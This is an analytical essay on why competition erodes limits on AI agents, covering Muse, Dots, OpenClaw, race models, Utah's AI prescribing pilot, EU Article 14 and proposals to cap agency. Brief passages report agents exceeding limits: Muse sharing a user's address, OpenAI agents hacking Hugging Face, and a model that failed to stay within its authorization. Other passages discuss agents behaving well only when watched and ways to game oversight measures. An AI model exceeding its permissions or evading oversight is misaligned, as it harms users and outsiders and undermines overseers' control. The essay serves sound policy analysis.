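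Steinberger's team had no revenue to protect, but it still felt pressure to loosen the limits. Users complained when the maintainers restricted the agent's workspace more tightly, but looser restrictions risked security incidents. Steinberger told GitHub that it was hard to find a default that was both convenient and safe enough. Version 2.0, released on 30 August, still left the sandbox off by default, as The Register pointed out in a critical review.

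### What Meta and OpenAI released

Meta soon offered similar abilities to people who could not have set up OpenClaw. Its agent Muse, which came out in the United States in September 2026, requires "no technical experience", according to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop*. Muse connects to a person's email, calendar and shopping accounts and works in the background.

Meta added limits that OpenClaw lacked. Muse asks before it sends an email or buys something, though it can do "low-risk" tasks alone. Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) says that purchases need approval every time, but users can let Muse take other steps without asking and choose how long that permission lasts. A separate security agent checks Muse's actions against the permissions the user has granted. Meta also delayed the launch after staff found ways around the safeguards in internal tests, according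 to a Reuters report cited in ChannelNews' *Meta’s New Muse AI Agent Can Send Emails, Make Payments & Shop*.

These limits did not prevent an early mishap. Matt Robb asked Muse to handle a listing on Facebook Marketplace, and it agreed a price with a buyer, gave out his address and arranged a pickup. Robb didn't realise anyone was coming. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, says it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used one Robb had already given. If he had given permission, Meta's approval system worked as designed and still left him unaware of what he had approved.

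OpenAI announced personal agents called Dots on 29 September. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* reports that they are widely seen as a response to Muse, which had reached an estimated 2.8 million downloads in two weeks. A Dot runs on its own cloud computer, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and keeps working when it has no assigned task. But when it works without a task, it can only read, so it can't send messages, change anything in an app, or control the browser.

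OpenAI gave up one limit and added another. In 2025, Isa Fulford of its ChatGPT agent team said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet* that the user had to initiate every task. Dots have more autonomy because they start work by themselves, but OpenAI restricts their reach when they do.

OpenClaw may have sped up this change, but it can't have started it. Fulford said in the same interview that agents should eventually do things without being asked. OpenAI also launched ChatGPT Pulse, which researches topics for the user each day, before the first version of OpenClaw existed. VentureBeat's *ChatGPT Pulse delivers daily personalized research* discussed it as part of a wider business interest in agents that anticipate people's needs. OpenAI wanted to remove the limit anyway, and OpenClaw showed that many people would accept an agent without it.

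### Why agents might outcompete advisers

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, gives a more general reason to expect limits to erode. Gwern compares "tool AIs", which only give people information, with "agent AIs", which act, and argues that people want results rather than advice. For example, a driver who asks for directions would prefer to be at the destination already.

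The economic part of the argument concerns bottlenecks. If a person's check takes up half the time of a trading decision, then even infinitely fast software can only double the overall speed. The check also becomes more expensive as the software improves. Suppose a job takes two minutes, one for the agent's work and one for a person's approval. Removing the approval doubles the output, so the usefulness cost of approval is 50%. If the agent becomes ten times as fast, the job takes 66 seconds with approval and 6 seconds without, and the cost is 1 − 6/66, or 91%. The person is as quick as before. (An agent that can start another job while it waits will lose less.)

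Human involvement may also stop improving results. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, the humans at first chose most of the moves. Gwern says that by about 2007, players were increasingly winning because their human opponent had made a mistake, sometimes just clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that chooses which data to study can learn more from less data, much as a medical trial that checks its results along the way can often stop early. There is also a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can always choose to only give advice, so it can match any tool when actions don't help and beat it when they do.

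Gwern acknowledges that the proof depends on the agent having learned when to do nothing. Developers impose many limits because they doubt the agent has learned this, and an agent that deletes the wrong job would have done better if it could only give advice.

The economic argument seems stronger, but it applies mainly to limits that keep a person in each decision. A sandbox or a spending limit takes almost no time to enforce and still lets the agent act. Gwern also accepts that regulation or the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but adds that "the pressure will always be there."

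### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of competitive pressure in a race to build the first very powerful AI.

In the model, n teams compete. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is called enmity. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

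Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, and that all have chosen the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The expected gain is therefore ε × se/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added a risk of ε for nothing, an expected loss of ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the two are equal:

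s = μ/(e × n), or 1 if that is smaller

With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for μ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
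| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More enmity makes disaster more likely, and in most situations so do more teams. More surprisingly, so does more information about capabilities. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. With enmity e = 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2. Makers of commercial agents are close to this situation because they can try each other's products on the day of release.

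Risk falls as μ rises, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. With five teams, e = 1 and μ = 5, teams that don't know their capabilities choose complete safety. For products, this means a company with a much better model can keep approval prompts and still compete, but companies with nearly identical models may compete by removing them.

The model fits products only loosely, though. It has a single winner, whereas Muse and Dots can both make money. It has no customers who would pay for safety, and no second round in which a company learns from an accident. It also leaves out everyone except the teams. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *IAEA Solution*, model a technology race that endangers outsiders, and find that rivals can sometimes avoid the race. To do so, the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards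 of leading are high, this works only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

### Why control might sell

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect market forces to favour control. They argue that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth using in a business. On this view, control is part of making an agent work, and a company that controls its agents poorly will lose customers.

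They concede part of Gwern's argument, that requiring a person to approve every action removes most of the benefit of automation. Either the person starts approving actions without checking them, or the product loses out to a less safe one. But they regard this as an extreme form of oversight. Companies can instead audit a system before release, monitor it for unusual behaviour, give it only the access it needs, make its actions reversible, or stop it automatically when it crosses a threshold. These methods preserve more of the benefit of automation because they involve a person only occasionally. The change of default in Claude Code fits this prediction rather well, since Anthropic replaced a person's approval with another kind of check.

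Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why races to the bottom did happen in American industries such as meatpacking, mining and steamboats. Companies in those industries could pass the costs of poor safety on to workers and customers, who found it hard to judge the danger. The races ended once regulation made the companies bear those costs themselves.

Their main modern example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader, while the more aggressive Cruise was about to close and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They think safety caused much of this difference. But the sample is very small, and Cruise fell behind partly because regulators revoked its licence. The example shows that carelessness can ruin a company when a regulator is watching, but it is weaker evidence about a market without one.

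In social media, by contrast, competition from TikTok pushed other platforms to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and companies gained little from restraint. Researchers still disagree about how these algorithms affect people, whereas a car crash is easy to trace to the car.

OpenClaw is a problem for another part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case. They wrote in 2025 that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI for consequential tasks, and that a system would have to prove itself in less critical work first. Less than a year later, a great many people were interested in giving a new and poorly secured agent access to their email and files. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures Project's reply to their essay, disputes both that safety concerns will slow adoption of advanced AI and that control is enough if the AI's own goals are wrong.

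Organisations behaved more as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. One chief executive of a large software company told Ars Technica that the company's devices could run only about 15 programs. Developers now cater to such customers. OpenAI's workspace agents, previewed in April 2026, ask before sensitive actions by default and let administrators control access by role, according to Particle News' *OpenAI launches workspace agents for ChatGPT*. OpenAI planned to offer large companies a test version of Dots only where an administrator enables it, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches Autonomous AI Dots Agents For ChatGPT Users*. Anthropic's change of default also reached its smaller plans before the rest.

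This suggests that business customers want control, though it doesn't show how much they would pay for it. Administrator controls also let each customer decide how much to limit an agent, which can be very little.

The day before OpenAI launched Dots, it said it would not release a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar of staying within scope and authorization", as CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reports. This sacrifice for the sake of control was probably fairly small, since Dots could run on the existing GPT-6 Astra. The decision also followed a summer in which OpenAI's agents had gained internet access and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face.

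### When a company keeps a cap

Much of the disagreement comes down to who pays when an agent fails. A company that cares only about profit will keep a cap if

harm prevented × share of it the company pays > customers lost × profit per customer

An invented company has a million subscribers to a personal agent, each worth $50 a year in profit. The agent has to ask before it sends any message. Without this limit, it would make an additional 2,000 serious mistakes a year, at an average cost of $5,000 each, or $10 million in total. Subscribers would bear $6 million of these losses and outsiders $4 million. Refunds, legal claims and cancellations would cost the company an amount equal to 60% of the subscribers' losses but only 10% of the outsiders', or $3.6 million + $0.4 million = $4 million. If 5% of subscribers leave for a rival because of the limit, the company loses 50,000 × $50 = $2.5 million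 a year. This is less than the $4 million it would lose by removing the limit, so it keeps it.

Small changes can reverse the decision:

| Situation | Loss the company avoids | Profit lost to rivals | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $4.0 million | $2.5 million | Keep |
| Weaker liability: it pays only 30% of subscribers' losses | $2.2 million | $2.5 million | Drop |
| Easier switching: 10% of subscribers leave | $4.0 million | $5.0 million | Drop |
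| Outsiders suffer $8 million of the $10 million | $2.0 million | $2.5 million | Drop |
| Outsiders suffer $8 million, and the company pays 60% of it | $6.0 million | $2.5 million | Keep |

The cap prevents $10 million of harm in every row. If approving messages takes $6 worth of each subscriber's time a year, or $6 million in total, the cap is worth having in all five cases, but the company drops it in three. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes much the same problem. It argues that markets, liability and regulation give AI companies reasons to be careful, but that these reasons are weaker than in other industries and competition can weaken them further. If companies would prefer to be more careful as long as their rivals were too, they face a collective action problem.

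Liability and the difficulty of switching are fairly easy to see in real products. A personal agent with a lasting memory may be hard to leave, because the user would have to teach a new one everything. This would help the company keep its users even if it limits what the agent can do. A free agent such as OpenClaw weakens that protection, because people can try it alongside the product they already pay for.

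Harm to outsiders is the hardest case for Narayanan and Kapoor, and their own account of races to the bottom explains why, since an outsider has no subscription to cancel. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, warns that Muse's memory may hold information about its users' friends, family and contacts, who never signed up for it. If Muse leaks that information, they may not find out which agent leaked it. Hugging Face was also an outsider, but a company can investigate an attack and complain loudly, which a private person usually can't.

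A company can also keep a cap as a default that users can switch off. Suppose that letting users switch off the approvals reduces the share who leave from 5% to 0.5%, and that 30% of users switch them off. If those users account for 30% of the mistakes, the company avoids 70% of the $4 million, or $2.8 million, and loses $0.25 million. Its net gain is $2.55 million, compared with $1.5 million under the strict cap. This may be why so many limits on agents are now settings. But if those users account for 70% of the mistakes, the company avoids only $1.2 million, its net gain falls to $0.95 million, and it would do better with the strict cap.

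Very large accidents don't fit the rule so well. Suppose an uncapped agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, which is an expected harm of $100 million a year. A company worth $5 billion can't lose more than $5 billion, so even with full liability its expected loss is at most $5 million a year. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise a version of this problem when they say that a company's eventual bankruptcy is little comfort if it does enormous damage first. They see it mainly as a reason to prevent any one company from gaining too much power. But the gap between expected harm and expected loss is larger for small companies, if their agents can do as much damage.

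### Evidence that would separate the two views

The order of events is useful evidence of whether competition removed a cap, but it isn't enough. If a company drops a cap soon after a rival launches without one, it might be following the rival, or both might have found that the cap did little good. Cancellation figures would help more. If the erosion argument is right, customers will leave capped products for uncapped ones and give the cap as a reason. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, customers will leave after accidents, and companies will tighten their limits in response even when no law requires it. Neither Meta nor OpenAI has published such figures for its personal agents.

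A developer could test this by giving a randomly chosen half of its new business customers a stricter default, then comparing renewals, accidents and the share who change the setting across the two groups. If the stricter group renewed at least as often, that would suggest customers value control. If it had fewer accidents but renewed less often, a company under competitive pressure would have a reason to loosen the default.

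Muse is another test case. Meta requires users to approve every purchase Muse makes but lets them waive approval for other tasks. The decision rule can explain the difference, because users who see a mistaken purchase on a bank statement ask for their money back, whereas nobody charges Meta when Muse gives someone's address to a stranger. If so, approval for purchases should last longer. If Meta made that approval optional after a rival did, even though mistaken purchases still cost Meta money, that would support the erosion argument. If Meta required approval before Muse shares an address, without a law or lawsuit forcing it to, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

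It would also help to know whether agents have become more reliable by the time a company removes a limit. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Narayanan, Kapoor and their coauthors have since proposed measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy. Suppose OpenAI one day lets Dots send messages during their unprompted work. If reliability had risen a great deal since September 2026, the read-only limit would look like a temporary precaution, as Bing's turn limit mostly was. But if reliability had hardly changed and a rival's agent was already sending messages unprompted, competition would be the more likely explanation.

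## Limits imposed on every developer

A law that binds every company removes most of the reason to drop a cap. When liability was weak, the invented agent maker stopped asking users before sending messages, because asking would have cost it $2.5 million a year in subscribers lost to rivals and saved it only $2.2 million. If a law made nearly all of those rivals ask too, so that 1% of subscribers left instead of 5%, the loss would fall to $0.5 million and the company would rather keep the cap. In the race model, too, the most capable team still wins if every team must take the same precautions.

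The approvals still take up $6 million worth of subscribers' time, because a common rule lowers the competitiveness cost but not the usefulness cost. The rule is worthwhile if the cap prevents $10 million of harm. If it prevents only $3 million, people end up $3 million worse off, and no rival can offer them a product without the cap.

Lawmakers could easily choose the wrong cap. If a 2025 law had required a person to approve every command a coding agent ran, Anthropic could not have replaced its approval prompts with auto mode, which stopped far more of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's tests.

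The 1% who still leave switch to a product the rule doesn't cover, such as one from a foreign company or a free AI agent like OpenClaw that people run at home. If many customers can do this, companies will press lawmakers to relax the rule.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

Medicine already has a limit that applies to every developer. In the United States, normally only doctors, some nurse practitioners and physician assistants can prescribe drugs, so a health app can't win customers by prescribing without a clinician. In October 2026, Utah waived this rule for one company, Nolla Health, and replaced it with narrower limits.

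A patient uploads photographs of their face and answers health questions. Nolla's software then scores the acne, picks a treatment and prepares the prescription. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), the software can choose from only eight medicines, all applied to the skin. It must block or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne.

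The list of medicines limits the software's efficacy, and physicians' reviews, which become lighter in three stages, limit its autonomy. The table combines HealthDay's patient numbers with the review rules in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

| Stage | Patients | Physicians' review | Minimum reviews per 100 prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve each prescription before it goes out | 200 |
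| 2 | Next 400 | Weekly review of every prescription after the software has sent it | 100 |
| 3 | All later patients | Monthly review of a sample of at least 10% | 10 |

Reviewing can therefore fall by 95%, but the stages do not add medicines to the list. As with Anthropic's sandbox, a firm limit on what the software can do makes less frequent checks less risky.

To advance, Nolla's software must reach the required patient numbers, agree with the reviewing physicians at least 95% of the time, and catch every "hard stop", meaning a patient whom it has to refer to a physician. The state must then approve the move, as Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains.

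An earlier Utah pilot suggests that the state takes these conditions seriously. Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions, began its pilot in October 2025. Six months later, physicians were still approving every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board had asked for the pilot to be suspended, but the department refused. The state later made it harder for Doctronic to advance. The revised agreement requires 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines, instead of 250 in total. The state also removed two drugs from the list.

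A 100-case test would usually stop Nolla if its true rate of agreement with doctors were well below the 95% standard, but it would reveal less about hard stops, which come up less often. The company reports agreement with doctors in more than 96% of its internal tests, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. Software with a true agreement rate of 96% would reach the 95% mark in about 79% of 100-case tests, while software with a true rate of 90% would reach it in only about 6%. If 20 of the 100 patients should trigger a hard stop and the software catches all 20, its true rate of missing them could still be as high as 14%. The state's office refers to meeting the standard over "hundreds of cases", so the first stage may have to last longer than 100 patients.

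Agreement also depends on how carefully the physicians review the prescriptions. A physician who accepts nearly every prescription may begin to approve them by habit, as some programmers do with permission prompts. Using two independent reviewers should help. HealthDay reports that the licensing board chooses a physician to oversee the reviews, which should also help.

By the third stage, review can reveal a pattern of mistakes but can't stop most of them. Suppose the software writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and gets ten wrong in the same way. A 10% sample has a 65% chance of including at least one of the ten (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and by then the patients already have the medicine. Reviewing a sample afterward is tolerable for a cream that might cause redness or peeling, but it would be a poor way to supervise a heart drug.

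The limits also tighten again after a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical failure, when the software's independent prescribing is paused and full physician review returns. Claude Code's auto mode has a similar fallback to human approval, but the prescribing software's developer can't change the trigger on its own.

Patients who need only a cream lose little because of the list. The app costs about $5 a month and specially mixed medicines about $50 a month, compared with $150 to $300 for a typical visit to a dermatologist. A patient who needs pills has to see a clinician anyway. The reviews may matter more to Nolla. If a physician takes three minutes per review and costs $200 an hour, two reviews cost $20, or four months of app fees. Reviewing one prescription in ten costs $1 per prescription on average. Nolla therefore has a strong commercial reason to reach the third stage,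 which gives the state a reason to check the figures itself, as it says it does.

Competitors can't get ahead by leaving out the physicians, because the agreement covers only Nolla and each rival needs its own. Nolla also remains liable for its mistakes. The state has agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules, but patients can still sue for malpractice, and the company must self-insure or buy insurance. In the decision rule for keeping a cap, this liability raises the share of the harm that the company pays for.

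John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, doubts that AI can meet the standards required to practise medicine alone. Zach Boyd, director of Utah's AI office, points to the shortage of health workers, long waits and high prices in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. Nolla has to report to the state every month, but no results from the pilot appear to be public yet. They could help settle the disagreement for acne.

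### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Utah negotiates limits with one company at a time, whereas Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets a general rule on human oversight. The rule applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU as well as to European ones, so a company that complies is not at a disadvantage to foreign competitors within the European market.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for faults, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to trust automated output too much. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

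This is much looser than requiring a person to approve each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exemptions for policing and border control.

The loose wording avoids the mistake of fixing one kind of approval prompt in law, but it also lets a system comply while its overseer does little. Drivers using Ford's BlueCruise could brake at any time, but that didn't prevent the crash in San Antonio.

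Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use. The rule covers an agent that screens job applicants, but generally not one that writes ordinary software or shops for its user, however long it works alone. So it doesn't cover most of the agents whose makers have been loosening limits.

The oversight duty has also not taken effect. It was due to apply to the main list of high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit and education, on 2 August 2026. An amendment that entered into force six days earlier postponed this to 2 December 2027, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026). For AI in products such as medical devices and lifts, the date is 2 August 2028. The amendment removes AI in machinery from the direct scope of these rules.

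Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a system already on the market before the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company could therefore launch a product in November 2027 and keep selling it without meeting Article 14. For software that changes every few weeks, whether this exemption lasts will depend largely on what counts as a significant change. Systems for public authorities face a stricter rule.

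Late preparation and competition from outside Europe probably both contributed to the delay. The official reasons are that technical standards were late and that countries were slow to set up the authorities needed for enforcement. Companies can't easily follow a rule before the standards exist. But the law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo notes in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the language around the amendment included "protecting Europe's competitiveness", and worry about foreign rivals probably made a delay easier to defend. Raposo, who considers the Act too demanding, thinks the changes mostly bought time. The new dates are fixed, so late standards won't postpone the rule again unless lawmakers pass another amendment.

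### Proposals to limit agency directly

Several researchers would classify systems by agency instead of use. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, want developers to stop short of the highest level of autonomy. Their scale runs from models that have no influence on what a program does next, through models that choose tools and decide when to continue, to models that write and run new code. They argue that risks to people grow as users give up control, and that a system with complete freedom to write and run code could override its users.

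Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy as writing and running new code "beyond predefined constraints", so their ban would permit Codex inside a sandbox. Without that qualification, it would remove some of the most useful products on the market, because nearly every coding agent writes and runs new code. What the ban covers therefore depends on how tight the constraints must be, which the proposal doesn't specify. The evidence from Claude Code also complicates the claim that risk always rises with autonomy, since taking people out of most approvals seems to have stopped more of the dangerous commands.

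*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* would measure agency inside the model. Its dimensions are preference rigidity (how consistently a system sticks to its preferences across tasks), independent operation (how far it proceeds without consulting anyone) and goal persistence (how hard it keeps trying when something gets in the way). Researchers would train a probe, a simple statistical tool that estimates each property from the numbers a model computes as it works. A controller would then push those numbers in the direction that raises or lowers the property:

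h ← h + αv

Here h is the model's internal state at one layer, v is the direction associated with a trait such as independent operation, and α is how far the controller pushes h along v. The controller adjusts α until the probe's reading reaches a target between −1 and 1. An agent running a power grid might have a low setting for independence and a high one for persistence. Regulators could set limits for each industry, insurers could charge more for higher readings, and a ceiling could apply to everyone.

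Nobody has shown that these sliders work for agency. The method comes from research that changed how a chatbot represented its user's traits, such as age or education. Changing how persistently an agent pursues a goal is quite different. The paper acknowledges that the approach needs testing. Its best argument is that an agent may behave well because someone is watching, and a probe doesn't rely on outward behaviour. That is a good reason to do the research, but it doesn't yet justify a legal limit.

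Feng, McDonald and Zhang, who defined the five levels of autonomy by the user's role, propose autonomy certificates. A developer would submit evidence about an agent to an independent body, which would set the highest level at which the agent may operate, given its abilities and the setting. One objection is that agents change too often, since a new model or one more tool could make last month's certificate obsolete. The body could require a new certificate after any major change, but this would slow updates.

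Utah's agreements already work much like this. Each covers a specific company, product and set of tasks, and the state permits more autonomy when the evidence supports it. This takes a lot of work. Overseeing an app that prescribes only eight creams and gels involves outside clinicians, a licensing board and monthly reports.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the danger lies in combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A driverless taxi, for example, is autonomous but can only drive, while a chatbot can discuss almost anything but only responds when prompted. Aguirre proposes stricter regulation for systems that are strong in more of these properties, the heaviest liability for developers of systems that combine all three, and a cap on the computing power used for the largest systems.

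Customers may want exactly this combination. Gwern argues that people prefer results to advice, and coding agents that work for hours on many kinds of problem already have a good deal of all three. Aguirre answers that tools without the full combination can provide most of the benefits. Waymo's growth shows that a narrow autonomous system can sell well. An equivalent is harder to imagine for a personal assistant, whose main attraction is that it can do a bit of everything.

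### Limiting capability instead

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits would move over time, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one.

Their suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text:

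perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each word or piece of a word that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it 1/2 has a perplexity of 2. Lower numbers mean better predictions.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also expected that using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. For instance, a company could stop improving its model's predictions and instead train the model to complete tasks, which would make it a better agent without changing its perplexity.

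Even a perfect measure of capability would not measure agency, which this kind of limit is supposed to control. A model has the same perplexity in Claude Code's Manual mode as in auto mode, where it needs fewer approvals. Limiting capability also holds back harmless uses along with dangerous ones, while restricting tools or requiring approvals lets a very capable model do careful work within narrow bounds. But a less capable model remains less capable even if someone removes its approval prompts.

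### Is agency easier to measure?

Each proposal gives an inspector something different to establish, and each leaves a developer some way round it.

| Proposal | What an inspector must establish | A way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | Whether the agent can run its own code outside set limits | Set very wide limits |
| *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* | Whether the probe's readings match the agent's behaviour | Train the model until the probe reads low |
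| Feng and colleagues | How much help the agent needs to pass a test | Make the agent fail when it works alone |
| Aguirre | Whether a system is strong in all three properties | Sell the parts separately for users to combine |
| Altman and Brockman | How well the model predicts text | Add skills through other training |

Some limits on agency are much easier to check than capability. An inspector can see whether a prescription is for one of eight medicines, or test whether a sandboxed agent can reach a website. The inspector can also easily measure running time and count steps, provided they include any agents that the original one starts.

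Check-ins are harder to verify. An inspector can confirm from a log that a physician approved a prescription, but not that the physician thought about it. The inspector could plant a few wrong prescriptions and count how many the reviewer catches, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. Limits on planning horizon and goal persistence are even harder to verify. The rewards used in training don't determine how far ahead the finished model plans, and an agent that gives up easily in a short test may persist in a long job.

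Limiting agency also gives regulators more to inspect than limiting capability does. A company can measure a model's capability once, before release, but the model's agency depends on the tools, permissions and instructions that each product adds. If ten leading models power 10,000 products with three permission settings each, a regulator has to test ten models for capability but 30,000 set-ups for agency. Users can also change the setting after an inspection. OpenClaw turned other companies' models into agents that act without being asked, and testing those models alone would not have revealed this behaviour.

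This favours limits that software can enforce on particular products in risky jobs over a single ceiling on agency for all AI. Utah can audit Nolla because the company must file reports and would lose its permission if it broke the terms, but the state gets no reports from someone who runs OpenClaw at home.
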